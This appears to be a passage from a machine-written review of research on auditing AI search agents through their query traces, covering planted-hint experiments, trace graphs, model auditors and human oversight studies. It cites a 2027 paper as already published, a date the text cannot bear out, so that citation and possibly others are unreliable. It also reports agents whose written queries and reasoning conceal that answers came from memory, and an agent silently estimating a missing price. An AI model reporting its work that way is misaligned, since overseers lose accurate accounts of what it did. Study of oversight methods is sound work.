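J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between the sets of pages from two runs is 0% if the sets are identical and 100% if they have no pages in common. For Qwen3.5, it was 63.87% between a run with the wrong hint and a run without one, and 63.77% between two runs without a hint. For both Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, the difference between the two distances was too small to distinguish from chance.

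So the hint had no measurable effect on the overlap between pages. But two runs without a hint already differed so much that a small effect could easily go unnoticed. Qwen3.5 also found about 0.27 more gold pages per run with the wrong hint, so its results were somewhat affected.

With the wrong hint, Qwen3.5's queries mentioned the planted answer 9 percentage points more often, close to the 8-point rise in how often its final answers gave it. An auditor who read the queries might have noticed a name that did not come from the search results. Nemotron's queries mentioned the planted answer only 2 points more often, although its final answers gave it 18 points more often, so its queries would have been a poor warning.

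The result for Nemotron is uncertain. In a second setup with different questions and settings, it never gave the planted answer in 25 runs with the wrong hint, though 68% of those runs ended without an answer the scoring program could read.

A planted hint also isn't quite the same as memory, because an auditor can see the hint in the conversation but not what a model remembers. Without a hint, the agents rarely ended up with the wrong answer, even though in most cases they had given that answer themselves before searching. So memory alone had little influence on these answers.

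Pagadala and colleagues ran a more controlled test that involved no searching. They gave four models passages that contained the correct answer, with and without an earlier reply that confidently gave a wrong answer. With the wrong reply included, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, while the other three models stayed within about two points of their original scores. The passages were the same in both conditions, so a list of Nemotron's sources could not have explained its extra errors.

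### Does splitting a question make the record more faithful?

Multi-step systems often break a hard question into simpler ones. If this makes a model depend more on the steps it writes down, its queries might be a better guide to how it reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question into sub-questions. In one, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in a single context, where it could see everything so far. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

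One of their tests put a mistake into a step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't depended on that step. Another told the model that the user thought a particular wrong answer was correct. The table shows the results as percentages, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
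|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts did best on both tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. The faithfulness result makes sense because a model can't be swayed by the wrong suggestion if it can't see it while answering a sub-question. With a single context, the model depended more on its written steps, but the wrong suggestion affected it even more than it affected ordinary reasoning.

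In a third test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. Answering sub-questions in one context did hardly better than ordinary reasoning, but answering each in a separate context did clearly better.

Search agents like those in ReAct keep their earlier steps in one context, so the mixed result is probably the more relevant one. The experiment also involved no searching. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generated a question about when each band formed and answered both from memory. Its final answer may well have depended on those dates, but they had no source that an auditor could check.

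No published study seems to repeat these tests on a search agent's queries, but later work on reasoning text gives some reason for caution. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests of how much models' answers depend on individual reasoning steps. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18% on a measure of how necessary the steps were, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning scored higher. The main comparison used school maths and judging whether a text was positive or negative. A strong model may not need written steps for such tasks, so the scores could be higher for a long search.

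*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a method that improves faithfulness on one measure may not improve it on another. The results for sub-questions in one context are an early example.

### Is it wrong to search for a guess?

People often search to check something they think they know, and a good agent should do the same. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks a candidate answer by splitting the question into parts and searching for evidence on each. Its instructions allow the agent to use the earlier explanation of the answer to write queries, but not as evidence.

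If a page confirms Lingle's party, it matters little to most users whether the agent guessed "Republican" before searching. Where the guess came from matters more when no page confirms it or when the agent ignored other possible answers.

Confirmation can be useful, but it needs to be checked. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, correct hints raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%, and both agents found more of the gold pages. But Nemotron opened a gold page in only 12% of runs, compared with 9% without a hint, so it must have given many of the extra correct answers without opening one. A preview or another page may have supported some of those answers, but an auditor would have to check.

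Reasoning text can also expose a guess. The agent that searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" wrote down its guess about progressive house just before the search. *AdaSearch* (2025) includes an automatic check for such signs, in which a language model reads an agent's record and judges whether the agent explicitly considered if its own knowledge was enough.

Some agents rarely mention problems with the documents they retrieve. Rousseau and colleagues had a language model check samples of reasoning for any mention that a document was false, irrelevant or untrustworthy, and it found almost none from Search-R1 and AutoRefine. Yet every system in the study answered at least 10% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when all the documents were false. A reader of Search-R1's reasoning would rarely have learned that the answer and the documents disagreed. People can also misread reasoning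 that does contain a warning.

An auditor who can rerun the model has better options, the simplest of which is to ask it the same question several times without search. If the model gives the same answer, the search may only have confirmed it. If the model never gives that answer without search, memory is a less likely source, though a search result could still have prompted the model to recall it. *SearchArt* (2026) uses the same method to choose training questions, prioritizing those that a model gets wrong every time.

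Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, describe a more precise test for a single search. They keep the question, the earlier steps and the query the same, but have the model write its next conclusion both with and without the passages that the query returned. The score for the search is

ΔR = R_with − R_without

R estimates how likely the model's conclusion is to be right, based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words. Sun and colleagues first used 50,000 earlier examples to work out how these probabilities relate to accuracy. A score near zero means that the passages barely changed how reliable the conclusion seemed. A search that turns an uncertain guess into a well-supported answer can score highly, so the test doesn't penalise useful confirmation.

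This score was designed as a training reward, not an auditing tool. Computing it requires access to the model's word probabilities, which a developer may have but an ordinary user usually doesn't.

Another approach is to choose questions that the model can't answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder to research, because people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

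The agents also finished far fewer of the new questions within a few searches, which would make sense if their short runs on BrowseComp were mostly spent checking answers they had guessed from memory. With questions this recent, an auditor can largely rule out memory as the source of a correct answer. This advantage won't last, since newer models may learn the same facts in training.

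## Can a trace of dozens of queries still be audited?

GoldEn Retriever made two searches for every question, so an auditor could quickly read its whole query trace. Today's agents can make dozens. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 150 BrowseComp questions. The median number of queries per run was about 6 for the agent that searched least, 21, 27 and 67 for the next three, and 103 for MiroThinker, which searched most.

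The queries are only a small part of the record. In the failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected for *SearchAuditor*, the full record averaged about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three quarters of that was text that the search and browsing tools returned.

People can carefully audit a long run by hand, but it is slow. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an audit of 20 research runs, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. The two annotators had master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking, and they agreed well (0.83, where 1 is perfect). One pass through all 20 runs took an annotator 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run, and few users would spend that long checking one answer.

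Most search sessions run by agents have far fewer than dozens of queries. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, nearly half of the sessions had a single query, and 90% of the others had ten or fewer.

### What fills a long trace

Much of a long trace is repetitive. *ITER* reports that across 26,482 runs by one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, neighbouring queries had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs. From the eighth search on, only 39% of results were new, and 54.9% of the pages the agent opened appeared again in a later search.

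Ning and colleagues used a language model to label how each query differed from the one before. It labeled 32% of consecutive pairs as near-duplicates, and these pairs returned mostly the same documents. In fact-finding sessions, the share of near-duplicates rose to 43% by the ninth step.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, a study of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, found far fewer. When an agent moved from one query to the next, the two were near-identical at most 1.5% of the time for five agents and 5.0% for the sixth. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the agents were different and this study counted queries as near-identical only if they shared at least 85% of their words.

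Comparing each query with the previous one also misses some loops. Pezzuti and colleagues found that small search agents often went back to an exact query from several steps earlier, tried a new wording, then went back again, probably because they were stuck. The longest of these traces had 186 searches.

Other queries belong to branches that the agent later abandoned. One question in the six-agent study gave clues to a US state, including its population growth and the year its governor married, and the answer was the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird. Kimi K2.6 searched for candidates such as Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix before it reached Idaho. None of those searches supports the answer directly, but they show which alternatives the agent considered. An auditor needs the search results to see why it rejected them.

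Across the six agents, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches added no new page from the dataset's list of evidence, even counting pages the agent opened afterwards. In the median run, only two or three searches added one. An auditor who could pick out those searches would have a short trace to read instead of a long one, but the researchers identified them using that list, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

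A long trace is itself a warning sign. Runs that ended in a wrong answer or no answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, probably because an agent that can't find the evidence keeps searching.

### Turning the trace into a graph

A chronological list doesn't show which of the earlier searches a query depended on. Sang and colleagues therefore turn each run into a graph. Every query is a node, together with its results and the pages the agent opened. There are also nodes for the original question, the final answer, and knowledge with no visible source. (The medians of 6 to 103 may include these three, so the true numbers of queries may be slightly lower.)

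*ITER* has an invented example that shows how the graph works. The question asks which player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class returned to the team that drafted him and then won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award in consecutive seasons. The agent searches for Bryant, then for the whole draft class, then adds the words "point guard". Four kinds of edge can connect the nodes:

- A constraint edge runs from the question to a query that addresses one of its requirements, such as "1996 NBA draft".
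- An evidence edge runs from a search to a later query, or to the answer, that uses something the search found. If the third search returned a page about Steve Nash and the agent gave his name as the answer, an evidence edge would connect the two.
- A failure edge runs from an unsuccessful search to the query that responds to it, for example a rewording after a search with no results.
- A prior-knowledge edge marks content that came from neither the question nor earlier results. "Point guard" would get one unless an earlier result had mentioned that position.

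A program extracts the queries, results and obvious failures. A language model then takes one query at a time and identifies the earlier searches that contributed to it. The method keeps a small set of those searches that covers everything the query reused. The last step splits the answer into names, dates and other facts and links each one to the searches that support it.

To test the method, two people independently drew graphs for 100 runs, and five of the researchers settled the disagreements. The automatic graphs had an average edge F1 of 0.860, a score that combines the share of the method's edges that were right with the share of the human edges it found. Splitting up the work was essential, because GPT-5.2 missed about 96% of the edges when Sang and colleagues asked it to draw the whole graph at once for 50 of these runs.

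Constraint edges raise the overall score. They scored 0.957, but they are the easiest to find because their words often come straight from the question. The other three kinds, which an auditor most needs, scored between 0.758 and 0.769.

Even a correct evidence edge doesn't rule out memory, since the model might have thought of Nash without the page.

### Can a judge tell from the queries whether the answer is right?

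Sang and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to measuring whether a query trace is enough for an audit. For each of 1,350 runs, from five agents on 270 questions, they gave GPT-5.2 the question, the agent's answer and the ordered list of queries, and had it judge whether the answer was correct. In a second condition, they gave it the full trajectory and required it to rely on that record instead of its own knowledge.

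The third method was a score calculated from the graph:

score = z(structure) + z(grounding) − z(prior knowledge)

The z means that the measures are put on a common scale before they are added. The measures depend on the type of question. For questions where each clue depends on the one before, as on BrowseComp, structure is the share of the edges leading to the answer that lie on the longest path to it. Grounding is the share of the question's requirements that queries on this path address. Prior knowledge is 1 if the answer contains something with no visible source and 0 otherwise. A run counts as correct if its score is above a threshold.

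The table gives the results as percentages. The last column follows from the precision and recall that Sang and colleagues report:

| Method | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the queries | 67.7 | 30.4 | 5 |
| Judge with the full trajectory | 73.8 | 47.5 | 7 |
| Graph score | 77.6 | 75.0 | 20 |

About 42% of the answers were right, so a judge that always said "wrong" would have scored about 58%. A judge that saw the queries scored about ten points higher, and seeing the rest of the trajectory added another six.

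The judge given the queries rejected seven in ten of the right answers, but 82.5% of the answers it accepted were right. A query trace was therefore enough to recognise some clear successes, about one run in six, but was of little use for the rest.

The graph score's lead is less impressive than it looks because Sang and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each agent and set of questions, using other questions where they knew whether the agent was right. They did not calibrate the judges this way. The graph score also accepted about four times as many wrong answers as the judge with the queries, so someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might prefer either judge.

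AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen right run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On BrowseComp, the AUC was 0.855 for the graph score and 0.771 for the confidence of the judge given the queries. But a simple statistical model reached 0.775 using only the number of queries, the number of pages opened, the length of the record and how often queries repeated.

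Unlike the judge, that model had learned from runs with known outcomes, but it did as well as the judge without reading any queries. It did better than the judge on WebWalker-Hard, a set of questions about finding information within websites, and worse on the third set, DeepSearchQA.

All of these judges were models. People might do better, especially if they know the subject, or worse if they lose patience after reading dozens of queries.

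### Ticking off the clues doesn't work

A natural way to audit a long trace is to check that the agent searched for each of the question's requirements. Sang and colleagues tested an automatic version, which counted a requirement as covered if any query in the run mentioned it and used the share covered to predict whether the answer was right. On BrowseComp, the AUC was 0.459, no better than chance.

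Counting only queries on the main path to the answer, with the same requirements, raised the AUC to 0.764. This is probably because an agent that keeps failing tries one clue after another and eventually mentions most of them, while a successful agent may stop early. An auditor who has only the list of queries can't make this correction without knowing which searches led to the answer.

Whether the searches found the right documents matters even more. On 366 questions in the six-agent study, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. This fits *LiveBrowseComp*'s finding that agents rarely answered correctly once the supporting documents were gone.

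Finding the document may not have caused the whole difference, since an agent that searches well may also reason well. But all six agents used the same search engine, so the wording of their queries must have had a large effect on what they found.

A reader may still be unable to tell which wording will work. A repeat of the study on the open web, with four agents and 200 BrowseComp questions, found the same mix of repeated, adjusted and completely new queries in runs that ended in right and wrong answers. The runs differed in whether the agent ever found enough evidence.

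### A well-ordered search for the wrong thing

Some runs look convincing but reach the wrong answer. In one BrowseComp run, the agent decided that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and Silk Sonic, his duo with Anderson .Paak, although nothing it had found supported this. It then collected more facts about them and kept going even when some contradicted the question. The run still got a high graph score because its queries addressed the requirements in an orderly way on the way to the answer.

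Sang and colleagues examined the 100 runs in which the graph score and the result disagreed most clearly. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. In the other 32, the answer was right despite a low score, often because the agent had searched far more than it needed to. Even in the highest-scoring third of BrowseComp runs, only 55.6% of the answers were correct.

The six-agent study has a similar case. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six, got the question about Idaho wrong. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 inferred from this that the state could be outside the US, chose Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the remaining clues to fit. It answered with the Himalayan monal, a kind of pheasant, after 38 searches, while Kimi K2.6 found the right bird after 37.

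GLM 5.1's trace would probably be easier to follow than Kimi K2.6's, because most of it is about one place, while Kimi K2.6's jumps from state to state. An auditor who judged the runs by how focused the queries looked could easily trust the wrong one. The best protection is to reread the clue about the border and consider what else it could mean, which requires the question more than the trace.

### Giving the audit to a model

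Liang and colleagues studied whether models can find the mistake in a long run. Their auditor receives the question, the agent's wrong answer and the full trajectory, and is told that the answer is wrong, but it has no access to the web or the right answer. It has to find the critical step, the earliest decision that put the run on the wrong path, then choose one of six causes and write repair instructions.

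*SearchAuditor* has a model audit the run in three ways. In the first, the model reads the run as a whole. In the second, it starts from each requirement that the evidence doesn't support and works backwards to the decision responsible. In the third, it lists what the question requires and goes through the agent's decisions in order. The model then compares its three reports with the original messages and chooses a diagnosis, which can differ from the one most of the reports give.

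With GPT-5.5, this method found the exact critical step in 44.9% of 1,243 failed runs, compared with 38.3% when the same model did everything in a single pass. Its answer was close enough to satisfy the annotators in 58.7% of the runs, and it got the step, the cause and the repair right in 32.3%.

These results come from relatively favourable cases. Liang and colleagues began with 1,674 failed runs and excluded those an auditor couldn't fairly diagnose, for example because the record was incomplete or several equally serious mistakes had combined. An ordinary user also doesn't know beforehand that the answer is wrong.

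*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which introduces a collection of 2,790 annotated runs, describes mistakes that models make when asked to find errors in a whole trajectory. Models can treat harmless exploration as an error, focus too much on the final answer, or miss an early assumption that shaped everything after it. The abandoned branches in a long trace make the first mistake more likely. The Uttarakhand run would be a good test of whether a model misses an early assumption.

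An imperfect diagnosis can still help. Liang and colleagues took 213 runs in which Kimi-K2.6 had answered *LiveBrowseComp* questions wrongly, went back to the step that *SearchAuditor* had identified, added its repair instructions and let the agent continue. This corrected 17.4% of the answers, compared with 9.4% when the agent started again from the beginning. Repairs from the single-pass audit corrected only 4.2%, fewer than starting again, probably because the agent continued from a flawed record with bad advice.

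The findings of the two failure studies seem to conflict on what usually goes wrong. Liang and colleagues blamed a failure to look for the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of their runs. In the six-agent study, more than half of the errors by five of the agents came from runs that never retrieved a gold document.

Much of the difference may come from how the two studies define the cause of a failure. An agent that settles on the wrong candidate at step five will probably never retrieve the right page. Liang and colleagues would record the bad choice as the cause, while the six-agent study would record the missing page. The earlier decision is usually more useful to an auditor, but a missing page is easier to verify.

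### What is left for a person to check

Producing a graph with GPT-5.2 costs about $1.88, far less than an hour or two of an expert's time. A person could start at the answer, follow the evidence edges backwards and open only the pages on that path. That could still be a lot of reading, since MiroThinker's longest chains on BrowseComp typically had about 26 steps.

The person would also have to check the graph's edges. About a fifth of the evidence edges in the automatic graphs were wrong, and the method missed about a fifth of the evidence edges that people had drawn. It also missed about a fifth of the prior-knowledge edges, so an answer may contain unsupported content even if its graph shows none.

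Contradictions are harder to find, because none of the four edge types is for facts that count against the answer. In the Silk Sonic run, the agent retrieved such facts and continued anyway. An auditor who followed only the supporting evidence might miss them, so it helps to check the final candidate against every requirement in the question, including any that the path leaves out.

Models also have trouble spotting omissions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that models auditing the claims of scientific research agents did better with DiscoveryAgent's structured record of where each claim came from than with the records of two other agents. But in one example from another agent, all three auditors missed that the final report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which can make results look better than they are. An auditor who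 checks only the claims in a report has no reason to look for a missing warning.

It is hard to say how much better a person would do, because people and models now often do these audits together. Liang and colleagues found it too slow for annotators to read every run unaided, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 first suggest where the errors might be. The annotators could reject its suggestions but may still have been influenced by them. Only one person labeled each run, so the study did not measure how often two people would choose the same step.

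Both methods also depend on a detailed record. Liang and colleagues used only models that show their reasoning, and Sang and colleagues' graphs can include only what the record contains. If a company hides the reasoning and shows only queries and sources, both the model that prepares the audit and the person who checks it have much less to work with.

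## Do query traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

No published study seems to have compared people who see only an answer and its sources with people who also see the system's queries. The closest experiments either show people something similar to a query trace or change how they display an agent's full record.

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) came closest to answering this question in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. They tested whether people were better at judging answers to HotpotQA questions when they could see each question split into two simpler ones.

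### Sub-questions with and without their answers

One of the questions asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning. The first sub-question asks who the businessman is (Neil Bush), and the second is "Who is Neil Bush's mother?" (Barbara Bush). Xie and colleagues tested T5-Base, a small language model they had trained to answer HotpotQA questions from the gold paragraphs. They gave it the original question and each sub-question separately, and recorded its answers.

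Fifty people recruited online judged whether T5 had correctly answered 100 questions, chosen so that half of its answers were wrong. Each person saw the questions in five batches of 20, with different information for each batch. Across the group, every question appeared in all five conditions, but nobody saw the same question twice.

| What people saw besides the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
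| T5's answer | 58.17 |
| T5's answer and the sub-questions | 56.57 |
| T5's answer, the sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 63.50 |
| The sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 53.07 |
| The gold paragraphs, the sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 57.00 |

In the last two conditions, people had to predict whether T5's main answer would be right without seeing it. People scored significantly higher in the third condition than in each of the others. They would score 50% by guessing.

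The sub-answers seem to have helped people catch errors. The reported recall suggests that people accepted 83% of the right answers when they saw only T5's answer, and 82% when they also saw the sub-questions and sub-answers. The share of wrong answers they rejected rose from about a third to about 45%, but even in the best condition they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Sub-answers could help people notice contradictions. If T5 answers "Laura Bush" to the original question but "Barbara Bush" to the second sub-question, even someone who knows nothing about the family can see that one of these must be wrong. Such conflicts were probably fairly common, because T5 still answered 64% of the sub-questions correctly when its main answer was wrong. A gain of five points therefore seems rather small.

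### How much are these sub-questions like queries?

The second condition looks most like a query trace, since people read the steps without seeing what each step found. It didn't help them, but this is weak evidence against query traces, because a different model wrote the sub-questions and they don't show what T5 did. The second sub-question would have included the name "Neil Bush" even if T5 had based its answer on a different founder.

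GoldEn Retriever's second query contains the name the system chose, so a wrong name would be visible. A real query trace therefore probably falls between the second and third conditions, because it can show the result of the first step but not of the last.

The sub-answers are less informative than queries in another respect, because T5 gave them in response to probes and didn't use them to answer the original question. They show whether T5 is consistent, but not how it reached its answer. An agent's queries are at least part of what it did, even if the answer sometimes comes from memory.

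T5 also didn't search, so none of its errors came from failing to find the right page. It has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its mistakes may be easier for people to spot than a newer model's. No condition included both T5's answer and the paragraphs, which is what users have when they open a source.

Xie and colleagues tested people on an even split of right and wrong answers, but T5 was right on 91% of the 676 questions they sampled from. At that rate, people who accepted 82% of right answers and rejected 45% of wrong ones would be correct about 79% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer would be correct 91% of the time. People who saw fewer errors would probably become less suspicious and might miss a larger share of them.

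### Sub-questions that people like and sub-questions that help

The sub-questions in that experiment were relatively good. The model that wrote them had hints about the task, and its developers had filtered out the poor results. Xie and colleagues also used 60 of the questions and 30 new people to test three systems that split questions without this help.

Accuracy was 58.33% with sub-questions from ModularQA, 57.67% with DecompRC and 53.11% with ONUS. None of these is a real improvement on the 58.17% the first group achieved with T5's answer alone, though the people and the set of questions were different. Poor sub-questions also seem to have made people doubt right answers. People accepted 69%, 65% and 54% of right answers with the three systems, respectively, compared with 82% when they saw the better sub-questions.

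Another 30 people ranked the sub-questions by how well formed, relevant and informative they were, and DecompRC's came last on all three. DecompRC builds its sub-questions from the words of the original question, much as GoldEn Retriever copies its queries, and the results can be clumsy, as in "which war during which the prussians occupied the pavillon du butard?" Yet people were significantly better at judging answers with DecompRC than with ONUS, which had ranked higher.

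The ONUS version of the same example shows how this can happen. Its first sub-question is what the French call "the war", and its second is which war it was. Both are easy to read, but they are in the wrong order, so the first makes little sense when the reader reaches it. Readability ratings for queries could be misleading in the same way.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. People preferred formats with a plan or a list of sub-problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

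Lim and colleagues included some problems from HotpotQA but planted errors in those problems in only two of the six formats, so most of the evidence on finding errors comes from maths and logic. GPT-5's original answers were all correct, so the experiment measured how well people check steps, which isn't quite the same as judging an answer.

### What does a record add when people have the source?

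In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) showed all 354 raters questions with a Wikipedia passage and a highlighted answer. The answer was wrong for half of the 100 questions. One group saw nothing else. For a second group, the sentence containing the answer was also highlighted. A third group could also see which phrases in the question and the passage referred to the same thing.

For example, one question asks who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. The extra highlighting connects "the film" in the question to the title in a sentence about Hayao Miyazaki, who wrote and directed the film. This helps because the passage also names the novel's author.

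| Highlighting | Raters | Overall accuracy (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 121 | 67.5 | About 45 |
| Answer and sentence | 117 | 69.7 | 47.1 |
| Answer, sentence and matching phrases | 116 | 70.2 | 49.7 |

The full highlighting significantly improved the raters' ability to spot wrong answers, but they still accepted half of these. They marked about 71% of the answers as correct, even though Lamm and colleagues had told them that the system was wrong about half the time.

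This is perhaps the best guide to how much a query trace might help a user who opens the source, and it suggests a gain of a few points. A query can also show which film or person the system was searching for. But the researchers made the highlights by hand to imitate a system that gives good explanations, so a real system might help less. Each question also needed only one passage, so the study didn't test the part of multi-step retrieval where a trace should be most useful.

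Extra material can also lead people to accept more answers without judging them more accurately. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared a source document alone with two other kinds of support for judging an AI's answer. People accepted more answers when given a language model's explanation and fewer when given a selection of retrieved passages. When the answers were lists or summaries, people were slightly less accurate with either kind of support than with the document alone.

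### Checking the work of web agents

Studies of web agents are closer to current practice, but they usually show the agent's steps to every participant. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) compared two interfaces that both showed these steps. The baseline added links to the pages the agent had visited. The other, HANSEL, added working copies of the most important pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the evidence highlighted.

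Fourteen people did eight tasks each, four with each interface. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks. People had up to five minutes to submit the right answer, correcting the agent if it was wrong, and could search the web themselves.

| | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, agent right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Right answer submitted, agent wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
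| Right answer submitted, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Average time when the submission was right | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. The difference in accuracy comes from only four tasks and was not statistically significant, but people became much more confident.

Every condition included the trajectory, so the experiment can't measure how much it helped, though participants' ratings and behavior give some hints. People rated the trajectory's usefulness at 3.36 out of 5, compared with 4.79 for the highlighted evidence. Some people using the baseline followed the trajectory as a set of instructions. One kept going back to it while repeating the agent's sorting and filtering in a separate browser. Auditing an answer this way is slow but can work well.

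In one error, the agent searched for flats in Highland Park when the user had asked about Detroit. A readable query should expose this mistake to anyone who compares the query with the request. But in interviews, some people said they checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without looking closely at whether those actions were right.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies of the agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed.

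The second study tested three kinds of summaries of finished runs, with the full record always available. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did."

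A list of sensible queries could easily have this effect. In the Silk Sonic run from the previous section, the system searched in an orderly way for the wrong thing, and a person who judged the run by its process would probably have accepted the answer.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record, linked the two, and compared this new interface with the record alone. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the record alone, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Their figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their average confidence in these mistakes was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the record alone.

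In other studies, better layouts have done little to improve people's accuracy, though some tasks left little room for improvement. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a model's raw reasoning with two visual versions of it. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 with the visual versions. The questions were easy, and every version showed the reasoning.

### Does a record make people trust too much?

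Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did hide the record from one group, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, although it contained reasoning and no searches. They gave people eight university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but would usually struggle to solve the problems. Each condition had 25 people:

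| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't really support this for the full reasoning trace. People who saw it accepted more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, which suggests that it helped them recognise right answers but not catch errors. The conclusion better fits the results for the one-sided argument, although with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

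People's ratings of the reasoning are a clearer sign of misplaced trust. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged a smaller share correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

These results may not apply to search, mainly because the participants had no way to look anything up. Users can check a search query by running it themselves or looking for the page it should have found. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

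A query trace may act like an explanation for people who only glance at it, because seeing 30 queries may suggest to them that the agent has been thorough. If people follow up on the queries, the trace may be closer to a set of citations. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common, but people often don't follow up on what they're shown. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it.

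What people say about their trust is also a poor substitute for measuring their mistakes:

- *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer with evidence from research papers. People said they trusted the language model less when they used it, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its answers.
- In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors that they had missed.
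- In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected outputs without ever producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect.

Users saying that a list of queries reassures them doesn't show that the list helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and their reassurance could even be a bad sign.

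When Sang and colleagues gave model judges only the queries, the judges rejected most of the right answers, which is the opposite of the mistake most of these people made.

### Checking a query piece by piece

The best result for checking work in steps comes from research on databases. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, tested DecoVal, a system that helps people check queries that a language model has written in SQL, the standard language for databases. An SQL query is more like a short program than a web search, because it specifies exactly what the database should calculate.

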